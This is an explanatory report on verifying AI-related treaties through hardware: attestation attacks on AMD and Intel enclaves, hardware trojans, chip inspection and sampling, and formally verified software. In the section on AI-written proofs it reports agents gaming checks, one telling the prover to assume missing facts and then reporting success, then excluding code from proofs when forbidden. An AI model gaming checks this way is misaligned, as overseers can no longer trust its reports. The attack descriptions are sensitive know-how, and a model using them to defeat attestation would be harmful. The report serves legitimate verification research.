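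The manufacturers sometimes fix flaws outside their threat models. In December 2025 AMD released updates for an attack that needed physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these updates as an extra layer of defence. The memory weakness is harder to fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the encryption on existing processors.

### Attacks in 2026 that need no physical access

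Researchers also forged AMD's reports with software alone in 2026, so guarding the hardware would not have been enough. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, redirected traffic inside the processor so that its security component treated the protections as set up when they were not. They could then read and alter a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation report. The attack requires control of the motherboard's firmware, which the operator has, and AMD's threat model includes this kind of attacker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack succeeded every time, and AMD published fixes for three generations of processors in April.

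A verifier can normally reject unpatched machines because the report includes the firmware version. AMD gives each version its own key so that an operator who breaks into old firmware cannot pass it off as the latest release. In simplified terms, the chip starts from a root secret and hashes it 255 − v times to obtain the secret for version v. Reversing a hash function is infeasible, so someone who steals the secret for version 10 can compute those for versions 9 and below but not the one for version 11.

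The method fails if the root secret leaks, since anyone with it can compute the key for every version. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that software can extract the secret from Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. AMD replied that it saw no need to act because the attack begins with a flaw it had already disclosed. That flaw is in start-up code that AMD cannot change after manufacture. A verifier should therefore probably refuse reports from Milan processors, whatever firmware version they give.

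Intel's problems have been less dramatic. In April, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responded to researchers who had inferred data from protected virtual machines by observing how those machines used shared parts of the processor. Intel said programmers could prevent this by following its guidance. Google's review of TDX 1.5 also found a way to leak confidential memory from the module that enforces TDX's protections.

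### Possible remedies

The direct remedy for the memory attacks is to mix a fresh value into the encryption at every write, so that the same data encrypts differently each time. This requires new processors and a way to track the changing values. In the meantime, programs can add random bits to sensitive data each time they store it, which takes extra memory. Intel warns that adding the bits only once just enlarges the attacker's dictionary of known ciphertexts.

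AMD lists physical and side-channel attack mitigations among the features of its newest server processors, the EPYC 9006 series ("Venice"), but does not describe them. The first servers were due in the last quarter of 2026. Until AMD explains the mitigations or outsiders test them, a verifier cannot know whether they include fresh randomness.

Recent Intel processors can store a short check value with each 64 bytes of memory and reject data that does not match. Of the three attacks, this integrity check helps only against Battering RAM, because it makes redirecting addresses much harder. It does not stop an attacker who only reads memory, as in WireTap and TEE.fail, or detect old data that an attacker has restored along with its old check value.

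Revocation means that the manufacturer lists stolen keys so that verifiers can reject them. It depends on somebody reporting the theft, and an operator who stole the key from its own server would have no reason to report it.

Other schemes let an organisation confirm that a processor is in its care. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Sakurai's version works with several manufacturers' chips, adds about five milliseconds to the check, and lets the owner withdraw its statement without waiting for the manufacturer. Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* similarly proposes combining trust in the chipmaker with trust in the data centre. These schemes suit a bank that rents servers from a cloud provider it trusts, but in the treaty case the operator itself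 would sign as the owner.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance comes closer to what two rival states need. Several independent organisations keep a public register of where each chip is located, and adding a machine takes a majority vote. Members may inspect the machine in person or fit beacons that reveal tampering. Sakurai regards this as too costly for ordinary use. Treaty inspectors would accept the cost more readily, but they would also need a secure enclosure around the processor and its memory, because someone could attach a device after the inspection.

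Independent attestation services check reports on a customer's behalf, which saves customers from maintaining lists of expected values and revoked keys. In 2023 Intel launched Trust Authority, which SiliconANGLE (2023) described as a way to separate the check from the company that owns the machines. Such a service receives only the signed report, however, so it cannot distinguish a report forged with a genuine key from a real one. Intel's service is also independent of the cloud provider but not of Intel. A rival state could run its own service, since checking signatures requires only public information, but it would still rely on Intel's keys.

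### What the certificates cover

The manufacturer's key certificate shows that a key belongs to a genuine chip at a certain firmware level. It does not show where the chip is, who has had access to it, or whether the key is still secret. Chuang and colleagues stole a key from a machine that met Intel's requirements throughout.

Official security certificates may not cover physical attacks. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) reports that the new AMD processors have FIPS 140-3 certification at level 1, the lowest level, which requires no resistance to someone who opens the machine. A Common Criteria evaluation could go further, but the manufacturer would write the security target. In line with its threat model, the manufacturer could assume that the machine is in a guarded building, and the laboratory would then have no reason to test attacks on the memory connection.

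A certificate for use under a treaty would need to cover an attacker who owns the building and has unsupervised access for years. None of the Intel and AMD processors that TEE.fail broke could pass an evaluation against such an attacker.

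## Checking a chip for hidden changes

Attestation relies on the chip that signs a report matching its design. An accelerator altered in the factory could leak its signing key. A hardware trojan is a deliberate hidden change to a chip, made during design or manufacture, that no software update can remove.

### Where someone could alter a chip

Most companies that design chips do not own a factory. They buy some ready-made circuit designs, use specialised software to arrange everything into a layout file, and send the file to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry produces masks, the stencils that set the pattern of each layer, and builds the chip on a silicon wafer. Other firms may then package and ship it.

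| Stage | How someone could alter the chip | Would comparing the chip with its layout file reveal the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased design blocks | A supplier hides a function in a ready-made circuit | No, because the file contains the hidden function too |
| Design tools | The software adds or weakens a circuit while it produces the layout | No, because the altered circuit is in the file |
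| Masks | Someone edits the layout file in transit, or the masks | Usually |
| Fabrication | A foundry employee swaps components or changes the chemical treatment of the silicon | Often for swapped components, rarely for chemical changes |
| Packaging | The assembler adds a second chip or substitutes another | Only if inspectors open the finished package |
| Shipping | Somebody swaps the device on the way | Only if inspectors examine the device after it arrives |

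The BSI's *Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes* followed production from the first design to the final product and found that an attacker could harm security or function at every step (idw, *Threat from Hardware Trojans*, 2024). Researchers at Tallinn University of Technology have put a trojan into a real chip. The trojan leaks data by varying how much power it draws.

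Attackers at several stages can also work together. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how severe a threat becomes when they do. A treaty verifier should probably assume collusion, because a government can give orders to every firm on its territory.

A chip that matches its layout file may still contain a trojan that was in the file from the start. If a company from a rival state designed the chip, the verifier has to examine the design as well.

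### What functional testing can find

Factories test every chip by feeding it inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. This catches manufacturing defects and trojans that are always active and change a tested output. But a trojan can stay inactive until a trigger arrives. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find it.

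Chips can also test themselves, but a trojan can include extra circuits that recognise the test and supply the right answers. The intruder in Juniper's firewalls defeated a software self-test. Measuring a chip's power use is cheap and may expose some trojans, but normal variation between chips can easily hide a change of a few components.

In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described a trojan that adds no components and moves no wires. A transistor is a switch whose behaviour depends on dopants, small amounts of other elements that the manufacturer adds to the silicon. An attacker can leave selected transistors permanently on or off by changing their dopants. The researchers showed how this could make a random number generator's output guessable while its self-test still passes. Such a trojan could limit a key store to four billion different keys, and ordinary pictures of its circuits would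 look normal.

A 2014 experiment made dopants visible under an electron microscope, so Huang (2023) is slightly too pessimistic in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, which describes dopant changes as invisible to most forms of inspection, including electron microscopy. Imaging dopants evenly across a whole chip would be expensive, but inspectors might manage it for one small circuit, such as the random number generator.

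### Comparing chip images with the design

The clearest detection figures come from a 2023 German study described in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The team had four chips, from manufacturing generations labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (a smaller number means a denser chip), and their design files. They could not alter finished chips, so one researcher made 40 small edits to the design files. The others had to find the mismatches between files and chips without knowing what or where they were.

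Researchers stripped down chips, took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers, and used software to compare each standard cell with the design. A standard cell is a small ready-made building block that performs one logical operation. They found 37 of 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

All three missed changes were in the 28-nanometre chip, and in each the researcher had replaced one logic cell with another. The researcher made six such replacements in each chip, 24 of the 40 cases overall, so the team missed half of those in the 28-nanometre chip. That chip also produced about two thirds of the false alarms. Overall there was roughly one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. A large accelerator probably has more than a billion cells, so at the same rate inspectors would have over 300,000 places to check by hand.

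In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to find out whether poor image quality or the cells themselves caused the misses. They looked at the vias, small metal contacts that appear as bright dots, and averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to reduce noise. This method found all 24 replaced cells and cut false alarms on the 28-nanometre chip from 343 to 91. On the 65-nanometre chip, however, it produced more than 5,000 false alarms because the software misidentified bright specks as vias.

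Better processing did not solve the whole problem, because some cells with different functions have the same pattern of vias. There was one such pair at 90 nanometres, none at 65, one at 40 and five at 28. In most of these pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. For example, an inverter flips a signal, while a buffer passes it on unchanged. An attacker who swaps one for the other reverses the output.

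Dorschel and colleagues used such swaps to design, but not manufacture, two altered versions of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping three cells at 65 nanometres, or two at 28, made the processor treat every program as having full privileges, so any program could read the keys in protected memory. A simple test that attempts a forbidden action would expose this trojan. Hiding it from tests would require a trigger, which means changing many more cells and leaving more changes for the imaging software to detect.

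The designer can remove the lookalikes with little effect on the chip. When the researchers barred the nine cell types in the five identical-looking pairs from a 28-nanometre design, its area grew by 0.013 percent, and the effects on speed and power were similarly small. An attacker could still insert a barred cell, but it would no longer look like any cell that belongs in the design. This works only for chips not yet manufactured, and it assumes an honest designer.

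Other design-stage defences have done less well. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams tried to secure 7-nanometre chip layouts against three attackers. Even their best layouts had exploitable weaknesses.

Current AI accelerators are made with process generations of about 5 nanometres and smaller. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to be more common at these sizes, so their results at 28 nanometres probably overstate how well inspectors would do on an accelerator. A separate security chip could use an older generation and contain far fewer cells, which would make it much easier to inspect.

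### What AI adds

Checking the cells leaves out the metal wiring that connects them. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) adapted a general image model from Meta to trace this wiring in electron microscope pictures. They used images of 14 chips, from 200 to 20 nanometres, and counted the errors that matter electrically, such as breaks and false connections. The error rate was 0.72 percent on chips the model had trained on and 5.53 percent on unfamiliar ones, compared with 22.25 percent on the unfamiliar chips for the best earlier method they could reproduce.

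This is progress for inspectors, who will often face a chip that nobody has imaged before. But reconstructing a circuit from pictures requires very few errors, so a 5 percent error rate is too high.

AI has also done little to speed up the slowest part of the work, which is preparing and photographing the chip. This requires expensive tools and can take weeks to months, whereas the trained model can run on an ordinary computer. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) says that a single organisation struggles to image enough chips to train good detection models. It considers federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without handing over their images. Rival states might find that easier to accept than sharing pictures of each other's chips.

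### Inspecting a chip without destroying it

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only the chips they take apart and can't check those running in the data centre. They can instead use infrared light, because silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Huang used a lightly modified digital camera to photograph chips through their backs while the chips were still attached to their circuit boards.

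Each pixel covered between 1.1 and 1.9 micrometres. A logic gate made with a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the camera could not show individual gates. It did show the number and size of memory blocks and other large circuits, which is enough to catch a substituted chip or a large addition. Inspectors would first have to remove an accelerator's cooling equipment to expose the back of the chip.

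Huang suggests combining infrared images with a self-test whose answer depends on much of the chip's internal state. A trojan that faked the answer would need extra circuits to track that state, and these would show up in the images if they were large enough. Huang roughly estimates that, at 28 nanometres, the circuits for a few extra bits would be large enough. The idea needs a proper test, because an attacker might spread the extra circuits thinly across the chip.

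X-rays can show much finer detail. In 2024 researchers in Switzerland imaged part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, according to the Swiss government's *New X-ray world record*. The previous limit was about 15 nanometres, which Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* describes as too coarse for the transistors in modern chips.

The Swiss method is slow and needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. It records about 14,000 points a second, so scanning a block of chip one millimetre square and one micrometre deep would take roughly 35 years. A large AI accelerator chip covers several hundred square millimetres. Laboratory X-ray machines are more practical, but their resolution is worse. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that one such machine needed about 240 hours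 for a single sample region before it was fitted with a faster detector.

Taking a chip to a synchrotron also means that somebody could swap it on the way back.

### How many chips to take apart

Inspectors can therefore examine only a sample in detail. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, suggest a rate of one device in 1,000 for their proposed security devices for AI chips. Let p be the share of chips that inspectors take apart and n the number of compromised chips. Each compromised chip escapes with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of sampling at least one is therefore

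1 − (1 − p)^n

If each chip has a p = 1/1,000 chance of being sampled and n = 1,000 chips are compromised, the chance of sampling at least one compromised chip is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 percent. With about 3,000 compromised chips, the chance rises to 95 percent. Aarne and Petrie also give the 63 percent figure, but their footnote mislabels the formula as the chance that no compromised chip is sampled.

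This assumes that inspectors always recognise a compromised chip. If they recognise each one independently with probability d, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n. The 2023 study found half of the replaced cells at 28 nanometres, so d = 0.5 can serve as an illustration.

But a cheater would probably put the same trojan in every chip, and a method that misses it in one chip will miss it in all of them. The chance of detecting it is then d × (1 − (1 − p)^n), which never rises above d no matter how many chips the inspectors destroy. d is close to zero when inspectors use ordinary electron microscopy to look for a dopant change.

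| Compromised chips | Inspectors always recognise one | They recognise each one with a 50% chance | There is a 50% chance that the method cannot see this trojan at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 48% |
| 20,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 50% |

Aarne and Petrie would save money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. If inspectors image one in ten of them, p falls to 1/10,000 for any trojan that only imaging can reveal, and the chance of imaging at least one of 1,000 compromised chips falls from 63 to 10 percent.

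Sampling is useful against bulk cheating. A state that wants to train a large model in secret on chips that give false reports needs thousands of them, so it would run a high risk of discovery if the inspectors' method can detect the change. Sampling does very little against theft, because one compromised accelerator or key store may be enough to steal a model. If inspectors sample one chip in 1,000, they will miss a single compromised chip 99.9 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of catching it, they would have to destroy 95 percent of the chips.

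### Trusted foundries and split manufacturing

A state can reduce the risk by having its most sensitive chips made in a foundry it has vetted, as the US Defense Department has done since the 2000s. This protects against tampering by foreign foundries, but not against trojans in purchased design blocks or design tools. Few countries can do the same, because a foundry costs billions of dollars and only a handful of companies own an advanced one. Rival states also distrust each other's vetted foundries, so some proposals would put international inspectors, or even citizen witnesses, inside the factory.

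Split manufacturing divides a chip's production among several companies. Fraunhofer IZM's *Split manufacturing* explains that no supplier can work out the whole system from its own part. An attacker at one foundry would not know which circuit checks privileges or stores a key, so a targeted trojan would be harder to place. But the overall designer still knows the whole system, and suppliers who collude can combine what they know. Split manufacturing is therefore more useful to a designer who distrusts the factories than to a verifier who distrusts the designer.

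### Random allocation

Aarne and Petrie propose assigning chips at random to testing laboratories and to buyers. An attacker who has corrupted one laboratory then cannot arrange for it to test the altered chips, and an attacker who has altered a batch cannot send it to a particular customer.

Suppose a factory makes a million accelerators and the imagined data centre buys 20,000 of them. An attacker who controls the deliveries needs to alter only one chip to get it into the building. If chips are allocated at random, each altered chip has a 2 percent chance of going there, so the attacker has to alter about 150 to have a 95 percent chance that at least one arrives. This raises the chance that the sample includes an altered chip from 0.1 percent to 14 percent.

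A serious attacker would probably still accept those odds. Sampling one chip in 100 would raise the chance of detection to 78 percent, but inspectors would have to destroy 10,000 accelerators, which would cost $300 million at $30,000 each. Random allocation and heavy sampling make more sense for small, cheap security chips.

The two states also need a lottery that neither can rig. Each could choose a secret random number, publish its hash, and reveal the number after the factory has finished the chips. The sum of the two numbers would then determine the allocation. Neither state could change its number after seeing the other's, because the hash would no longer match.

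### Seals and enclosures

Tamper-evident packaging protects a chip between the factory and the data centre. International nuclear inspectors have long used metal seals with a random pattern inside, which they photograph before use and check against the photograph afterwards. A similar seal on a crate of accelerators would show whether somebody had opened the crate on the way, but not whether the chips had been altered before they were packed.

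Once the chips are installed, the verifier must also guard against tampering by the operator. A secure enclosure is a casing that resists tampering, reveals it, or disables the device when it happens. Aarne and Petrie do not expect such enclosures to be perfectly tamper-proof, at least at first, and would have inspectors check randomly chosen devices for signs of tampering. This requires a register of who holds each device. Devices could also log when they lose power, so the operator would have to explain any interruption.

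Checking a casing does not destroy the device, so inspectors can check far more than one in 1,000. If they check one device in ten on each visit, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one opened device per visit once 29 devices have been opened. If only one has been opened, monthly visits would give them a 72 percent chance of finding it within a year, provided the operator cannot repair the casing.

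A year is too long if the purpose is to prevent theft, because by then the thief has copied the weights. To stop the theft, the enclosure has to erase the device's keys as soon as somebody breaks in. The payment terminals that Cambridge researchers defeated with a paperclip had sensors for this purpose. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures as an open research problem.

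## Open designs and formally verified software

Comparing a chip with its design file is of little use if the design itself contains a hidden function. A maker can partly address this by publishing the design so that anyone, including a rival government, can examine it. For software and some circuits, the maker can also publish a formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or design meets its specification. A verifier can then check the proof on its own computers instead of relying on the maker or a laboratory.

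A proof also covers cases that tests miss. Suppose a key store's specification allows it to release its key only to programs on a list, but somebody has added code that also releases the key if it receives one secret 64-bit number. Testers would almost certainly miss this code, as they would a hardware trojan's trigger, but a proof has to cover every possible input, so nobody could prove that the key store meets its specification. Proofs can be very long, but a small program can check them, and two rival states could each write their own checker.

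### The seL4 kernel

The main example is seL4, an operating-system kernel from a research group in Sydney. A kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the machine, so an attacker who takes it over controls everything running on it. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. According to Heiser's *seL4* (2026), seL4 has 10,000 to 12,000, because it controls only access to memory, processor time and communication between programs. File systems and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in its cars since 2024.

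In July 2009 the team finished proving that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification describes and does nothing else. This rules out buffer overflows and many other common errors. On some processors, automatic tools also prove that the compiled machine code behaves like the C code, so users need not trust the compiler. Further proofs show that, if the system is set up correctly, one program cannot change another's data, take its resources or obtain its secrets without permission.

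The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as its mathematical model describes and that nobody has tampered with it. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists about 1,200 lines of start-up code and 340 lines of assembly (instructions written directly for the processor) that the proofs do not cover. Network cards and accelerators can write directly to memory, and the proofs assume that they do not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover secrets that leak through timing. Under a treaty, an operator could attach a device to the memory connection, as in the TEE.fail attack, and the proofs would no longer apply.

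Each proof applies to particular processors and settings. The 32-bit Arm, 64-bit Arm and RISC-V versions have the main security proofs on at least one platform each, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists only the correctness proof for the 64-bit Intel and AMD version. All of the proofs are for a single processor core, so seL4 is a better fit for a small security device than for a data-centre server. An operator who ran it across a server's dozens of cores would be running a version that nobody has proved correct.

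The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional defects in the verified code since 2009, but some defects in every kind of code that the proofs assume to be correct. According to the foundation's *seL4 News*, a 2026 release focused on problems outside the proofs, several of which Anthropic had reported. The foundation promotes the kernel, so it isn't neutral, but this pattern is what one would expect if the proofs work.

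The first correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. The proofs have since grown to well over a million lines. Heiser adds that the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so doubling the specification quadruples the work.

Designers therefore try to keep the part that needs a proof small. Klein (2010), in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, describes a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks with different secrecy levels. Linux, with about a million lines of code, handles the traffic. When the user switches networks, a trusted program of about 2,000 lines deletes the running copy of Linux, clears the network cards and starts a fresh copy. Even a malicious Linux could not carry data between the networks, provided the underlying kernel and the small program work correctly. The imagined data centre's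 gateway could likewise enforce its cap on outbound traffic in a small, separate program.

The kernel and its proofs are public, but the designs of most processors that run it are not. NIO developed its system on top of the kernel in-house.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is an open design for a root of trust, the chip that checks a machine's first software and holds its keys. Google launched the project in 2019, and lowRISC, a British non-profit, maintains it. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebooks on sale contained the first chips, made by Nuvoton, and that Google expected to have them in its data centres later in the year. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the chip designer Rivos announced the tape-out of another version, Darjeeling, in October 2025, meaning that the finished design had gone to the factory.

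The chip lets a buyer take over ownership and control the chip's updates. The maker could then no longer send a malicious update to one site without the owner's approval, though two rival states would still have to agree on who holds the owner's key.

The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC attacked OpenTitan chips with lasers and measured their side-channel leakage. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* mentions vulnerabilities and hardening measures but gives few details. The institute is also the project's official testing partner, according to its *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, so its verdict is not fully independent. But the test tools are public, and a rival state's laboratory could repeat the attacks.

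OpenTitan publishes the chip's logical design. The factory's layouts for standard cells and memory remain closed, as do the analogue circuits, including the physical noise source used to generate random numbers. Inspectors who wanted to compare a chip with its layout would need those files from Nuvoton and its suppliers.

Caliptra is a smaller open design that companies build into their own processors and accelerators. It measures the chip's firmware and signs the result. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it, and Google says that developers are adapting parts of OpenTitan for it. The SemiAnalysis newsletter article *Caliptra* predicted that every data-centre chip from those four companies would include it, but a prediction is weaker evidence of adoption than chips on sale. A company can adopt Caliptra and keep the rest of its accelerator secret, including the memory encryption. Buyers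 cannot easily tell whether the finished chip contains the published design unaltered.

### CHERI

A root of trust mainly protects a machine as it starts, while CHERI, a processor technology from Cambridge University and the US research institute SRI International, protects programs as they run. A program normally finds data by its address in memory, which is just a number, so a faulty program can calculate a wrong address and read or overwrite the wrong data. Buffer overflows, the most common weakness in the Masaryk data on certified products, work this way.

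A CHERI processor replaces plain memory addresses with capabilities. Each capability contains an address, the limits of the memory that the program may use, and what it may do there. A program that handles a 100-byte message gets a capability for those 100 bytes, and the processor stops it if it tries to read byte 101. The processor also keeps a hidden tag with each capability. If a program overwrites a capability as ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and refuses to use the capability. A program can pass on a narrower capability but cannot make a wider one. CHERI does not protect against a program that misuses data it is allowed to read, or against a backdoor in the processor.

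Arm built a prototype processor, Morello, and began giving boards to researchers in 2022. That year Thomas Bauereiss and colleagues proved that programs cannot forge capabilities under Morello's written definition, but the proof does not cover Arm's circuits, which are closed. Codasip, a European company, has offered a CHERI processor design for licensing, and the British firm SCI Semiconductor has announced small CHERI controllers. lowRISC has two projects that use CHERI. The CHERI instruction set and at least one small processor core are open, but commercial makers can keep their circuits secret. The early products are mainly for embedded devices, not AI data centres.

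### Matching a program to its source

Publishing source code helps only if the machine runs a program made from it. British examiners read Huawei's code but could not match it to the software in the networks. With a reproducible build, the same source produces an identical program every time. The maker publishes its tools and settings with the source and removes anything that varies between computers, such as dates and folder names. Laboratories in several countries then compile the source separately and compare the hashes of their results with the hash of the shipped program, excluding the maker's signature. Nobody could add extra code without being detected unless they corrupted every laboratory's build in the same way. The Debian project, which publishes a widely used version of Linux, can already reproduce most of its packages.

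The comparison fails if every laboratory uses the same corrupted compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described a compiler that adds a backdoor to the programs it compiles and to new copies of itself, with no trace in the source code. Laboratories can check for this by building the compiler from source with a second, unrelated compiler and then using the result to build the same source again. The final output should match the original compiler bit for bit.

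Chips have no equivalent, because nobody can recompile a chip and compare hashes. Inspectors have to compare images instead.

### Weaknesses in a public design

Outsiders can read an open design and still be unable to tell whether an unexplained choice helps or harms them. Anyone could read the Dual_EC_DRBG standard, but the formula did not show whether somebody knew the secret number linking its two points. The NSA influenced the internal tables of DES, the US cipher standard of 1977, without explaining why, and cryptographers suspected a backdoor for years. In the early 1990s it became clear that the tables instead protected the cipher against an attack that the public had not known about. The real weakness of DES was its short 56-bit key, which had been visible all along.

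Aarne and Petrie suggest that states that distrust each other review a design together and justify each choice over the alternatives. The states could replace an unexplained number, like Juniper's Q, with one derived from the hash of an agreed phrase, which makes a backdoor harder to plant but does not rule it out. In 2014 cryptographers showed that a dishonest designer could try many innocent-looking derivations until one gave a weak result. The states could prevent that by drawing the number jointly, as in the lottery for allocating chips.

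Joint review should work best for software and the logical design of a chip. The science of physical defences is less established, and they are harder to verify formally, so Aarne and Petrie think states may need to design secure enclosures together from scratch. Baker and colleagues list thoroughly vetted open designs for secure start-up, confidential computing and tamper-proofing on AI chips as work still to be done.

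### Proofs written by AI

Cost has long been the main obstacle to formal verification, and AI has recently cut it sharply. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a tutorial for F\*, a programming language designed for proofs, dates the change to late 2025, when AI agents became able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs. A small checker still verifies every step, so an AI's mistakes cannot make a false proof pass. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) rely on such a checker in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* to verify cryptographic code already in production.

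Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. Even if both had worked on it every day, that would be less than one person-year, compared with 11 for the first seL4 proof. The comparison leaves out the cost of running the agents, and the two proofs differ in what they cover. The xv6 proof covers several cores running at once, but it does not show that one program cannot read another's secrets.

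The proof has 1.6 million lines, or about 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with about 24 per line for seL4's first proof. The checker verifies the proof, so people do not have to read most of it. The proof covers the compiled program directly, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Whenever the researchers changed the kernel and recompiled it, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. Repairs this fast could let a manufacturer patch a verified product and soon have a valid proof again.

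The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and an error in the official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor, which shows that the assumptions behind a proof can be wrong too. The agents also took shortcuts. One changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get around a bug. A theorem about recovery after crashes was empty because it assumed that every restart began with the original disk contents. A project document mentioned the problem, but the researchers had not read it in full.

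Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, used agents to write nearly all of a 77,700-line collection of security software at the German company secunet. The checking tool confirmed 49,280 conditions. For one encryption method, the agents needed about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. From that single comparison, Philipp estimates that the agents reduced effort by a factor of 20 to 40. Much of the software has been proved only to be free of run-time errors such as reading outside its memory, which is a far weaker result than the seL4 proof.

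In one program, the agent swapped two inputs when deriving encryption keys. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order, and the mistake appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with a standard implementation. An agent also made failing checks pass by telling the tool to assume the missing facts, and then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded code from the proof in many places instead.

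Progress has also been quick on single theorems from the seL4 project. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) reports that a small AI prover solved 52 percent of 660 theorems, up from 27 percent in earlier attempts. Another system solved up to 77.6 percent of a seL4 benchmark, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on 43 larger projects and concludes that they struggle more with organising a whole project than with individual proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the same, and had to design the main concepts themselves.

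AI has therefore made proofs much cheaper to write, but experts still have to decide what to prove and check that the final theorem states what they intended. The largest savings so far come from a teaching kernel and a collection that includes prototypes, not from certified products.

### Should a high-level certificate require a proof of the code?

Common Criteria level 7 requires proofs that the mathematical models of a product's security rules, interfaces and design agree with one another. But the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs & Certification* explains that level 7 accepts an informal argument that the code follows the design. The code could therefore contain a hidden function that the proofs would not detect.

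The evaluation levels date from the 1990s, when nobody had proved the code of a general-purpose kernel correct. They also have to suit hardware, where a proof of the design does not show that the factory built that design. Few evaluators can judge such proofs, and makers, who pay for the evaluation, have little reason to ask for a harder evaluation.

Klein estimated that the seL4 proof cost about $350 per line of code, or $700 including the tools, compared with a quoted $1,000 per line for a level 6 evaluation. This comparison overstates the savings from the proof, since an evaluation also covers other matters. Klein also argues that evaluators would have less to check by hand, mainly the specification and a model of the programming language that they could reuse for other products.

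A proof would have caught some of the failures in certified products. An attempt to prove that Juniper's output always passed through the second random number generator would have failed, because it never did. A proof would have exposed Infineon's flawed Fast Prime method only if the specification had required a much wider choice of primes. Otherwise, Infineon could have proved that its code implemented the method correctly. A correctness proof would also have missed the timing leak in Infineon's signature code.

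Requiring a proof at levels 6 and 7 now looks reasonable for small security programs, such as a key store's firmware or the loader that identifies a model's weights. It would be unrealistic for a whole accelerator or a gateway that runs Linux. Some makers already attempt such proofs. *Formal Proof of a Secure OS Full Trusted Computing Base* (Bolignano, 2019) describes ProvenCore, an operating system that the French company Prove & Run proved down to the code and aimed at the highest levels. Certificates should include the exact theorem, its assumptions and a proof that foreign governments can recheck, even if the maker shows the source code only to those governments. Laboratories would still have to test for timing leaks and physical attacks.

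## The proposal for a neutral certification body

A government that can recheck a proof on its own computers must still rely on others to watch the factory, guard the keys and decide which products pass. National schemes do part of this work, and several belong to intelligence agencies. The Trustless Computing Association, a small non-profit in Geneva and Rome, proposes that a new international organisation, the Trustless Computing Certification Body, do all of it. "Trustless" means that users would not have to trust any company, technology or person without checking.

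Rufo Guerreschi, an entrepreneur who had campaigned for global democracy since 2000, leads the Trustless Computing Association. According to the association's *Our Journey*, the project began in 2015, and the association launched the certification body in preliminary form at a Geneva conference in 2021. The body had a statute and a list of requirements, but in October 2024 the association was still looking for founding states.

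### A thin phone and a control computer

The Trustless Computing Association's *Trustless Computing Certification Body* sets out two products. One, Seevik Net, is a mobile device two millimetres thick for confidential and diplomatic communication. The user would carry it in a leather wallet or attach it to the back of an ordinary smartphone, and keep using the phone for everything else. The ITU's *Introduction to the Trustless Computing Certification Body and Seevik Net Initiative* (2023), the listing for a talk at a UN forum, describes the device as for non-classified messages, so governments would keep their own equipment for secrets. TRUSTLESS.AI, a start-up linked to the association, made a proof of concept and closed in September 2023. Startupticker.ch's *Company profile* shows that it had first aimed the device at very rich people and others at high risk.

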